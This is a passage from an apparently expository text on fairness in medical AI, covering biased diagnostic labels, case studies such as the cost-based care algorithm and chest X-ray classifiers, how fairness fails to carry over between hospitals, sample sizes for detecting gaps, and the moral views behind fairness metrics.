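Suppose a disease affects 200 of 1,000 patients in group J and 300 of 1,000 in group K. Doctors have diagnosed every case in group J but only 200 of the 300 in group K, where appointments are harder to get. The records therefore show a prevalence of 20% in both groups.

A developer trains a classifier on these records. In each group, the classifier scores 200 patients at 80% and flags them, and scores everyone else at 5%. The flagged patients include 160 of the 200 diagnosed patients in each group, but only 10 of the 100 undiagnosed patients in group K.

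| | Group J | Group K, against the records | Group K, against true disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% | 84% |
| Share ill among those with a score of 80% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Share ill among those with a score of 5% | 5% | 5% | 16% |

The classifier satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds, equal accuracy and calibration within groups when evaluated against the records, but it actually misses 43% of ill patients in group K and 20% in group J. A fairness penalty would change nothing, because there is no gap between the groups in the records for it to penalise.

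Now suppose the hospital tests a sample of patients from both groups for the disease, whether or not they have a diagnosis, and the developer retrains the classifier on the test results. Nothing changes for group J. In group K, the new classifier catches 240 of the 300 ill patients, including 80 of the undiagnosed ones, and flags 35 of the 700 healthy ones.

| New classifier, group K | Against the records | Against true disease |
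|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 90.5% |

The new classifier treats the two groups equally well. As in the earlier example of biased labels, accuracy in group K seems to fall and a new gap in false positive rates appears because 80 newly found cases count as false alarms in the records.

### When cost stood in for illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied the cost-predicting algorithm mentioned earlier. American health systems used this commercial product to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, excluding race.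 The health system in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The team compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health. The scores were nearly fair as predictions of cost. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

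Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an algorithm that predicts cost accurately has to underestimate how sick Black patients are. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other causes of the cost gap, including transport problems, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination.

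To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients above the 97th percentile, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used race and each patient's health in the year to be predicted, which no algorithm could know in advance. A better label should therefore not be expected to achieve 46.5%, though the figure shows how large the disparity was.

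The team also trained three new models in the same way on three different labels. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
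| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions lowers performance measured by cost by about a quarter and raises performance measured by illness by about 40%. The switch also nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the group that would get help.

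The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then replaced cost as the prediction target with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, without a fairness penalty or separate thresholds.

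Doctors had corrected little of the bias by themselves. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black. Among patients with similar scores, the health system would have reached 18.3% by choosing at random and 26.9% by choosing those with the worst predicted health.

The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too. The count relies on diagnoses in medical records, so it leaves out illness that no doctor has recorded. It also measures need, while the programme is meant for the people who would benefit most. Health systems assume that the people with the greatest need would benefit most, but Obermeyer and colleagues did not test that assumption.

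Developers may be able to spot a bad label before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a metric, AEquity, based on how learnable each group's data are. Among patients with high predicted total costs, AEquity differed between Black and White patients by 0.47. Among those with many predicted chronic conditions, it did not differ significantly. But in the low-risk group, it differed by race whichever label the researchers used, so developers can't simply use AEquity to accept one label and reject another.

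### Pain instead of the radiologist's grade

In knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint gradually wears down, it is unclear whose judgement the label should record. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from factors outside the knee, such as stress, or from knee damage that the grade doesn't capture.

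In 2021, researchers in the United States tested these explanations by training a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from the X-ray alone. They had 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 people, and kept 1,295 of those people for the final test. On the pain scale, Black patients were 10.6 points worse off than the others on average. The researchers then compared patients whose knees looked equally bad, first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction:

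| Adjustment for severity | Remaining racial gap in pain | Share of gap explained (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% (3% to 16%) |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% (33% to 56%) |

The network explained 4.7 times as much of the gap as the grade did, which suggests that the X-rays show painful damage that the grade leaves out. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, which it could not do by recognising race alone. But networks can often recognise race in medical images, and predicting more pain for Black patients would shrink the gap by itself, so recognising race could still account for part of the 43%.

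The new label worked best with diverse training data. When the researchers left all Black patients out of training, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. With equally large training sets that included Black patients, it accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much.

The choice of label could affect who gets a knee replacement. The researchers looked for knees with both severe pain and severe disease, the most likely candidates for surgery. When they judged severity by the network's prediction instead of the grade, while classing the same number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. Nobody knows whether these additional patients would benefit from surgery, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network had used.

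Pain is also a noisy label. The network explained only 16% of the variation in reported pain, and the grade explained 10%. Two people with the same damage may describe their pain differently, and stress or poor sleep can make pain feel worse. But a purely visual grade is a poor alternative if it leaves out damage that causes pain, because relieving pain is a main purpose of treatment.

### How reliable are chest X-ray labels?

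The labels in large X-ray collections are usually extracted by software from radiologists' reports. In the audit mentioned earlier, a radiologist working with Zhang and colleagues checked 1,200 "No Finding" labels from such software, about 200 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups, and agreed with only 64.1% of them. More than 400 of the reports therefore described some abnormality, although those patients count as healthy in the dataset.

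The label was most reliable for patients aged 18 to 40 and least reliable for those over 80. Classifiers performed worst on patients over 80, so bad labels may explain part of the age gap. The gap may also exist because older patients often have several conditions at once, which makes their reports and X-rays harder to interpret.

The audit found no significant difference in label accuracy by sex or ethnicity, but with about 400 reports per ethnic group, it could easily have missed a difference of less than about 7 percentage points. Because the radiologist saw only the text of each report, the audit tested the labelling software and could not detect disease that the original radiologist had overlooked in the image.

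Zhang and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores with death in hospital and length of stay, which hospitals record more reliably. Among patients with the same predicted probability of being healthy, those whose ethnicity was neither White nor Black died more often and stayed longer. Length of stay also differed by age. These differences could reflect illness missing from the labels, but older patients may stay longer for other reasons, so length of stay is a doubtful measure of lung disease.

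### Can biased test data reveal a biased classifier?

In 2021, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* reported that classifiers wrongly cleared patients from under-served groups more often than other patients. It concluded that the classifiers reproduce doctors' underdiagnosis and may amplify it. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue that the experiment could not establish this.

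Their main objection is that the test data came from the same collections as the training data. If doctors had underdiagnosed some group, the labels would be wrong in both. A classifier that had learned to underdiagnose the group would agree with the test labels and could look fair, like the first classifier for group K. A fair classifier would find disease where the labels show none and would look biased, like the retrained one. Interpreting the gaps as underdiagnosis by the classifier requires assuming that the test labels are right. But then the training labels, drawn at random from the same data, must be right too, and the classifier can't have learned underdiagnosis from them.

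Bernhardt and colleagues also point out that the prevalence of the label "No Finding" differed between the groups. In the Stanford collection, 7% of White women and 9% of Black women over 40 had this label, compared with 15% and 21% of those under 40. As with groups D and E earlier, a single threshold can then produce unequal error rates even if the labels are right. Developers can correct for this by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds. If the labels are wrong for one group, Bernhardt and colleagues think relabelling the images is the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

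They do not claim that the classifiers were fair. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022) also criticised the study, and a published reply addressed both critiques.

The objection is convincing about the cause of the gaps, but it doesn't show that the gaps are harmless to patients. The audit by Zhang and colleagues found similar label accuracy across ethnic groups, which makes errors by the labelling software a less likely explanation for racial gaps, though errors by the original radiologists remain possible.

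Bad test labels can also exaggerate a real gap. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), which examines software that outlines tumours in scans, calls this the "Biased Ruler" effect. With flawed reference outlines, one measure of the disparity between younger and older patients rose from 0.080 to 0.106.

### Recorded diagnoses compared with blood tests

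To find out how much illness the records miss, researchers need a measurement that doesn't depend on whether a doctor ordered it. UK Biobank provides one because it took blood from every participant on enrolment. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared those blood tests with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Among people whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of it. The equivalent figures were 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia.

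The team then trained models to choose which people without a recorded diagnosis to test. The models differed only in their training label, which was either the recorded diagnosis or the blood test result. When the hospital could test 10% of people, the models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia than the models trained on test results.

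For diabetes, the entire difference came from non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their unrecorded cases, and the model trained on blood tests found 89%. The blood-test model did this by selecting for testing 74% of the non-white participants who had no diagnosis, while the diagnosis model selected 26%. With either model, only about 3% of the non-white people selected had a result in the diabetes range.

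Even the blood test may be biased. It measures glycated haemoglobin, which can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in White people with the same blood sugar, so some of the extra cases may not be diabetes. A single abnormal result can also be temporary. Of 23 people with an unrecorded diabetes-range result who were tested again a few years later, only 10 were still in that range.

Which anaemia model scored better depended on the label used to evaluate them. One model was trained on blood tests and the other on diagnoses made in the five years after enrolment. The blood-test model's AUROC was 0.08 higher for detecting low haemoglobin at enrolment, but 0.06 lower for predicting the later diagnoses. A developer who evaluated the models against later diagnoses, as is common, would have rejected the one that was better at finding people with low haemoglobin.

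Records missed less anaemia in disadvantaged groups, although one might expect them to miss more. Among people with low haemoglobin and no earlier record, non-white participants were 14 percentage points more likely than white participants to get a diagnosis or treatment within five years, and the most deprived fifth were 11 points more likely than the least deprived fifth. The severity of the anaemia did not explain these differences. A developer who raised every disadvantaged group's recorded prevalence on principle would have made the anaemia labels worse.

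### What can a developer do with biased labels?

Adding patients from an under-served group does not help if their labels are wrong. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that even fairly weak label bias can make a classifier trained on a disadvantaged group's data worse for that group than one trained without it. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) helps explain why. In its experiments on medical images, researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, then tested the resulting classifiers on correct labels. If a network could not easily tell the groups apart, it mostly learned the right rule from the other group. The easier the groups were to tell apart, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group.

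Relabelling is expensive, so some developers try to estimate the missing diagnoses instead. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease* treats the most likely undiagnosed patients as cases until the case rate in each racial or ethnic group matches an outside estimate of prevalence. Those estimates limit how accurate the labels can be. They come from a study in Chicago and a meta-analysis, and may not fit another hospital's patients.

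Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, use the stage at which doctors find a disease. Early kidney disease causes no symptoms, so doctors usually find it only if they order a urine test, while late disease often shows up in routine blood tests. If nearly all the cases in a group come to light late, doctors have probably tested that group too little. The method has three steps:

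1. Estimate how fast the disease progresses and how often doctors test each group, treating each person's true stage as unknown.
2. For each undiagnosed person, estimate the chance that they would have had a diagnosis if doctors had tested them as often as a well-monitored reference group.
3. Use those chances to fill in the missing diagnoses, then train the prediction model on the corrected labels.

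Among 123,460 people in UK Biobank, those with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a urine test. The model trained on the original labels underestimated risk for people without diabetes, with 155 cases for every 100 it predicted. Training on the corrected labels reduced this to 101. But both counts include diagnoses that the correction filled in, so this check is partly circular.

Simulations are a better test because the true answer is known. In the underdiagnosed group, the correction reduced the number of true cases per 100 predicted from 134 to about 101 when all its assumptions held. When the simulated test missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the correction reduced the number only from 133 to 120. Relabelling may therefore not be the only remedy, though Bernhardt and colleagues suggest it might be, but the alternatives depend on assumptions that cannot be confirmed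 from the records alone.

Before correcting a label, a developer needs a way to check it. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, sets three conditions for an independent measure of clinical need. The measure must not depend on the training label or the data behind that label, clinicians must be able to defend it as a measure of need, and it must come from outside the model's data pipeline. UK Biobank's blood tests come close to meeting these conditions, but later diagnoses do not, because they depend on the same access to care that shaped the original records.

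*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adds that developers should consider outcomes a model should not predict. A model could predict an acceptable stand-in for illness well but predict something unacceptable, such as race or past spending, even better.

Automatic checks are not yet reliable enough to replace such measurements. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a rule for deciding whether a gap between groups comes from wrong labels or from the model. In simulations with only one of these causes, the rule identified the cause correctly in all 144 cases. In the 48 runs with both causes, it identified only the model in 21 and only the labels in 27.

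## Does the balance hold for new patients and other hospitals?

Even with a good label, a classifier that serves two groups equally well in one test may not do so at another hospital, where the patients, referring doctors and scanners may differ. A measured gap of zero between the groups is also an estimate, often based on so few patients that another random sample would have given a different result.

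### How a closed gap reopens

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of severe cases of a disease and 60% of mild ones in both group A and group B. At the hospital that developed it, two thirds of the ill patients in each group have severe disease, so sensitivity is 80% in both. At another hospital, doctors refer patients from group B earlier, so only a third of the ill patients in that group have severe disease. Sensitivity there is still 80% in group A but only 70% in group B. The classifier is the same, so the 10-point gap comes entirely from the pattern of referrals.

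Real hospitals differ in many ways at once. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, used six public collections of chest X-rays. The two largest come from Boston and Stanford:

| Share of images | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| From Black patients | 15.6% | 5.4% |
| Taken from the front or back, not the side | 64.5% | 85.5% |
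| Labelled as showing no finding | 39.8% | 10.0% |
| Labelled as showing fluid around the lungs | 20.0% | 38.6% |
| Labelled as showing a collapsed lung | 3.4% | 8.7% |

In the models Lotfinia and colleagues tested, the typical race gap in false positive rate was twice as large in Boston as at Stanford.

Yang and colleagues break the gap at a new hospital into parts:

new gap = old gap + change for group 1 − change for group 2

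Each change is the difference in that group's error rate between the two hospitals. For example, one classifier trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A developer with only the Stanford test results would have had no sign of this gap.

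### Six X-ray collections and 3,456 classifiers

For their main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 classifiers on the Boston images, one for each combination of four tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The tasks were to recognise an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs, or no finding. Patients were grouped by age, race, sex, or sex and race together. The training methods were ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO, averaging the network's weights, and two kinds of adversarial training. Fairness meant that a classifier missed or wrongly cleared the same share of ill patients in each group.

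The team first measured how much each classifier had learned about patients' groups by freezing the trained network and fitting a simple model to predict the group from its internal representation. The classifiers that encoded more group information also had larger fairness gaps. The correlation ranged from 0.59, for sex and collapsed lung, to 0.82, for age and "no finding". This doesn't prove that the information caused the gaps, since the same training settings may affect both.

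Debiasing worked well on Boston test images. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and adversarial debiasing could close this gap with similar AUROC. However, among classifiers for "no finding", those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have lower precision and larger gaps in calibration. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex.

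The results were similar for photographs of the eye, where the share of retinopathy cases missed differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. Methods that hid or reweighted the groups narrowed such gaps with little loss of AUROC. In skin images, the gaps were already under 2 percentage points, and most methods, including ordinary training, did well.

The team then tested the Boston X-ray classifiers on the other five collections, two from Maryland and one each from Stanford, Spain and Vietnam. Classifiers with a high AUROC in Boston tended to have a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98, so a developer could have relied on the Boston result. For collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race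 together, the correlation was −0.50, meaning that the fairest classifiers in Boston tended to be among the less fair ones elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, five had a negative correlation and another three had a positive one below 0.5, so the Boston results were a poor guide to fairness elsewhere in half of the combinations. Classifiers on the Pareto frontier in Boston were often no longer on it at the new sites.

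Different disease rates explain only part of the gaps between groups. When the researchers balanced the test images so that the disease was equally common in every group, some gaps shrank but others remained large. They used one threshold for all groups in each collection, so setting separate thresholds locally might have closed some of the reopened gaps.

### Choosing a classifier that travels well

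A developer usually has to choose a classifier before seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways to choose using only home data, after excluding classifiers whose AUROC was well below the best. They compared each choice with the fairest classifier that could have been picked in hindsight, across 42 combinations of new site, task and grouping.

Choosing the classifier that encoded the least group information gave smaller gaps on average at the new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, an adversary without access to the disease status gave the smallest average gap there, although it would be expected to discard useful signs of disease, based on the earlier argument about severity and prevalence. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (MIT News), Trafton describes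 the advantage of adversaries over methods like GroupDRO as slight.

The published P-values make the finding look more certain than it is. One of them is about 10⁻⁹³, which no rank test of 42 results against 42 others could produce. The team seems to have applied the test to 1,000 random resamples of those results, in which case the P-value mostly reflects how many resamples they drew. The 42 combinations also share classifiers and patients, so they aren't independent. Still, the finding makes sense, because a classifier that has learned that collapsed lungs are rarer in Black patients in Boston may be less accurate at a hospital where the rates differ. The case against hiding group information is strongest when the new patients resemble the old ones, so both findings can be right.

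Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested the link more directly by removing group information after a network had learned it. They used a mathematical projection to erase the information a linear model could use to predict age, race and sex from the output of two ready-made image encoders. They trained small classifiers on the encoders' output for the Stanford images, both before and after erasure. Before erasure, the classifiers wrongly cleared ill patients under 40 more often than those aged 60 to 80.

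| Encoder | Gap before erasure | Gap after erasure | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 16.7 points | 5.4 points | About 0.02 |
| RAD-DINO | 13.6 points | 10.1 points | About 0.01 |

With BiomedCLIP, patients over 80 were served slightly better than those aged 60 to 80 before the erasure and slightly worse after it. The race gap appeared to halve, but the change could be due to chance. These results suggest that encoded age contributes to the age gap, at least in this collection. The erasure was incomplete, since a more flexible network could still identify sex almost perfectly from the RAD-DINO representation.

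Askari and Golnari also measured gaps on one of the Maryland collections, but did not repeat the erasure there. They report a different fairness pattern in that collection and chose not to pool the two sets of results. Part of the difference comes from the choice of comparison group. In both collections, the classifiers wrongly cleared patients aged 40 to 60 more often than those aged 60 to 80, by 7 to 9 points at Stanford and 6 to 10 in Maryland. But the classifiers wrongly cleared men and women about equally often at Stanford, while in Maryland they wrongly cleared women 1 to 4 points more often.

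Most developers don't test whether their results hold at other hospitals. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that reads pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested it at an outside centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven studies compared groups of mothers, and five found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 points. None tested a debiasing method on new patients in a planned trial. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* points out that when subgroup results are missing, we don't know whether performance is equal, but their absence isn't evidence of harm.

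### When the worst group improves and the gap grows

A balance can also fail to hold within a single dataset. Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, used records of 768 women of Pima heritage, a Native American people with high rates of diabetes. They compared a simple logistic regression with a small neural network that had an adversary trying to guess the patient's age group. On the main test set of 154 women, the two models caught these cases:

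| Age | Women with diabetes | Caught by the baseline | Caught by the debiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 16 | 10 (62.5%) | 9 (56.3%) |
| 30 to 50 | 29 | 19 (65.5%) | 19 (65.5%) |
| Over 50 | 9 | 5 (55.6%) | 7 (77.8%) |
| Gap, highest minus lowest | | 10.0 points | 21.5 points |

Sensitivity for women over 50 rose by 22 points, from the lowest of any group to the highest. Sensitivity for women under 30 fell slightly and became the lowest. As a result, the gap between groups grew by nearly 12 points. If sensitivity for women over 50 had risen only to 65%, the gap would have narrowed slightly.

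The debiased model is marginally better on worst-group performance, with a lowest sensitivity of 56.3% instead of 55.6%, but it is clearly worse on parity. A hospital that wants to miss fewer cases would look at the counts. The debiased model catches two more cases among older women and one fewer among younger women, and it raises two more false alarms overall.

Two patients are far too few to support either verdict. Yata and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with five other random splits of the data into training and test sets:

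| Average over five splits | Baseline | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, under 30 | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| Sensitivity, 30 to 50 | 57.2% | 59.9% |
| Sensitivity, over 50 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Gap | 32.8 points | 30.3 points |

The 22-point gain disappeared. Women over 50 were on average the best-served group rather than the worst-served, and the baseline's sensitivity for them ranged from 56% to 100% across splits. Debiasing narrowed the gap in three splits, widened it in one and left it unchanged in one. The average improvement was 2.5 points, while the standard deviation of the gap was about 28 points for the baseline and 27 for the debiased model.

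The study can't isolate the effect of the adversary, because the baseline was a different kind of model. In the tuning runs, the same network with the adversary switched off caught 65% of all cases, as many as the final debiased model. The researchers also chose the adversary's strength using the main test set, as they acknowledge. The experiment is much more useful for showing how unstable a fairness result can be than for testing adversarial training.

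### How many patients does it take to measure a gap?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. For accuracies of 85% and 80%, this is 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900. The number depends on how accurate the classifier is:

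| Accuracy in the two groups | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 430 |
| 85% and 80% | 900 |
| 75% and 70% | 1,250 |

Adding patients from the larger group helps only up to a point. Detecting a gap between accuracies of 85% and 80% still takes about 500 patients from the group with the lower accuracy, however many come from the other group. The retinal study had 200 images per group and accuracies mostly between 70% and 80%, so it had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

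Detecting a gap between sensitivities of 85% and 80% requires 900 ill patients in each group, or 9,000 people tested per group if 10% have the disease. Showing that a debiasing method shrank a gap by 5 points requires about twice as many patients if the original and debiased models' errors are independent. It requires fewer than that if both models tend to fail on the same patients.

Showing that accuracy is nearly equal in two groups takes slightly more patients than detecting a 5-point gap. If accuracy is 82.5% in both groups, a study needs about 1,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of showing that any gap is smaller than 5 points.

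*Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* (Drukker, Armato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine teams' models on chest X-rays from 814 patients with COVID-19. The two best models both had an AUROC of 0.95 for separating mild from more severe disease. In three of 12 subgroups, the winner's sensitivity differed by more than 10 points from its sensitivity in the comparison group, while the runner-up had no gaps that large. But for agreement with radiologists' severity scores, the winner had no significant gaps and the runner-up had one.

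The test set included 31 Asian patients and 33 patients aged 85 or older. If about a third of each group had moderate or severe disease, as in the whole test set, the result for one of those patients would change the group's sensitivity by 9 or 10 points. The largest difference in sensitivity was 26 points, for patients under 30 in the lowest-ranked model, with a confidence interval from 9 to 48 points.

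Even very large datasets can leave too few patients in each subgroup when researchers divide them finely. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared the AUROC of two models that predict death in intensive care in each of 158 subgroups, using 50,650 test admissions in total. Such differences matter because choosing one model over another can help some patients and harm others. The difference clearly exceeded a preset minimum in nine subgroups, but only one of those, patients with heart conditions, was large enough for a reliable conclusion. In simulations, the method also raised too many alarms for small subgroups.

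### When software changes the image first

A hospital can change the balance between fairness and accuracy without changing the classifier. Many scanners now use AI to reconstruct a clear image from a noisy one, which allows a lower dose of X-rays or a faster MRI scan. American regulators have cleared more than 80 such products. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) added simulated noise to chest X-rays and brain scans, cleaned the images with three kinds of reconstruction software, and gave them to classifiers trained on the original images.

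Diagnostic performance barely changed. On chest X-rays, average AUROC varied by only about 1%, even at noise levels where standard measures of image quality had fallen by 9%. The balance between groups moved more. The team measured the largest difference between groups in sensitivity or false positive rate for 12 findings and three types of software, which gives 36 comparisons for each patient trait:

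| Trait | Significant increases in the gap | Significant decreases |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 8 | 0 |
| Age | 4 | 8 |
| Race | 0 | 0 |

Chance alone would produce about two significant changes in 36 tests, so the results for sex and age probably reflect real effects. The race results had wide margins of error and don't show that race gaps were stable. Across all tasks, the gap between the sexes grew by a median of 24%, but it started small. A typical gap of 5 points would grow by about one point, although some gaps changed by about 5 points. None of the changes on the brain scans were significant.

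Retraining the reconstruction software with a fairness penalty reduced the median increase in unfairness for sex from 24% to 8%. But Wohlrapp and colleagues recommend correcting the classifier first, because most of the unfairness was already there. A hospital that installs new reconstruction software should still repeat its subgroup tests, since a check of overall accuracy would probably not reveal a change in fairness.

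### What monitoring can and cannot detect

Patients and practices also change over time at the same hospital. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed three models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, using data on 1.74 million operations in the US veterans' health system. The researchers trained the models on data from 2013 and checked them every quarter until 2023. They also ran a second version of each model that was recalibrated automatically whenever predictions for the whole population drifted too far from the observed rates.

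Some gaps opened only after training. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell more for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups without closing the new gap. The accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three original models. Recalibration returned this gap almost to its starting size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the death model and made no difference in the pneumonia model.

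The gap in the pneumonia model's calibration between men and women shrank because calibration got worse for men, an unintended levelling down. Recalibration then helped men more than women, which left a larger gap than in the model that was not recalibrated. Someone who looked only at the gap would therefore have chosen not to recalibrate.

This kind of monitoring works when outcomes are reliably recorded, as deaths are. It works less well for screening, because patients whom the classifier clears often get no further test, so the hospital may never learn which of them were ill. Any bias in the recorded diagnoses also biases the monitoring. Without outcomes, a hospital can still track the mix of patients, the image quality and the share of each group that the classifier flags. A sudden change in these measures is a useful early warning, but the hospital can't tell from it whether errors have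 become more or less equal across groups.

Small groups are a problem even in national data. Only 9% of the operations were on women, and in the 2013 test set, the pneumonia model's sensitivity was 18 points lower for women than for men, with a confidence interval from 1 to 34. Davis and colleagues could not study racial groups other than Black and White patients. A single hospital has far less data. Detecting a drop in one group's sensitivity from 85% to 80%, while a comparison group stays at 85%, requires 900 ill patients from each group. A hospital that sees 50 ill patients from the affected group each quarter would need four and a half years to collect that many, and its patients or equipment may change again in that time.

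Checking more often creates more false alarms. A hospital that tests 12 subgroups every quarter at the 5% level should expect to find two or three statistically significant gaps a year even if no real gaps exist. Pooling data from several hospitals gives larger samples, but it can hide a gap at one of them. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists problems that researchers and policymakers have yet to solve, including how to test for changes in fairness, how to update a model that has become less fair, and when to switch it off.

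## How should a fairer model be weighed against a more accurate one?

Suppose a hospital has tested two classifiers on enough of its own patients to trust the results. One is more accurate overall, and the other performs more equally across groups. The choice between them depends on how much equality is worth compared with accuracy, which further testing can't determine. Any score that ranks the two models relies on a judgment about that relative worth, whether or not anyone has argued for it.

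### The moral view behind each score

Overall accuracy counts every patient equally, so if one group makes up 90% of patients, the model that works best for that group will usually score highest. The accuracy gap measures only the difference between groups, so it is zero whether accuracy is 95% in both or 55% in both. Worst-group performance measures only how well a model does for the worst-served group. Paul and colleagues link it to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged members of society.

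Wilms and Heitz describe two other views. Prioritarians care about everybody's welfare but give extra weight to people who are worse off. Sufficientarians want every group to reach an acceptable minimum. Baumann (2025) also argues in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that technical definitions of fairness contain implicit moral choices.

These views disagree about the two debiased retinal models described earlier. The table uses their results on the 400 test images:

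| View | Score | Appearance-optimised | DR-status-optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient counts equally | Overall accuracy | 74.75% | 71.75% |
| Groups should be equal | Accuracy gap | 7.5 points | 0.5 points |
| The worst-served group comes first | Accuracy in that group | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| The worse-served group counts extra (here double) | Weighted accuracy | 73.5% | 71.7% |
| Every group should get enough (here 70%) | Groups that reach the minimum | Both | Both |

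The models have nearly the same worst-group accuracy. The DR-status-optimised model is half a point more accurate for darker-skinned patients but 6.5 points less accurate for lighter-skinned ones, so a prioritarian would favour it only if each darker-skinned patient counted more than 13 times as much as each lighter-skinned one.

All these scores weight a missed case and a false alarm equally. On the test set, the DR-status-optimised model misses 6 fewer cases than the other model but raises 18 more false alarms, so it does less total harm if a missed case is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold rises to about 23 times if 10% of lighter-skinned and 15% of darker-skinned patients have the disease, as in the earlier screening example.

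### Combining accuracy and equality in one number

Paul and colleagues propose a score called conjunctive accuracy improvement, which compares a debiased model with a baseline:

score = α × (fall in gap) + (1 − α) × (rise in accuracy)

The weight α runs from 0, where only accuracy matters, to 1, where only the gap matters. Compared with the retinal baseline, the appearance-optimised model narrows the gap by 5 points and raises accuracy by 8 points, while the DR-status-optimised model narrows the gap by 12 points and raises accuracy by 5 points.

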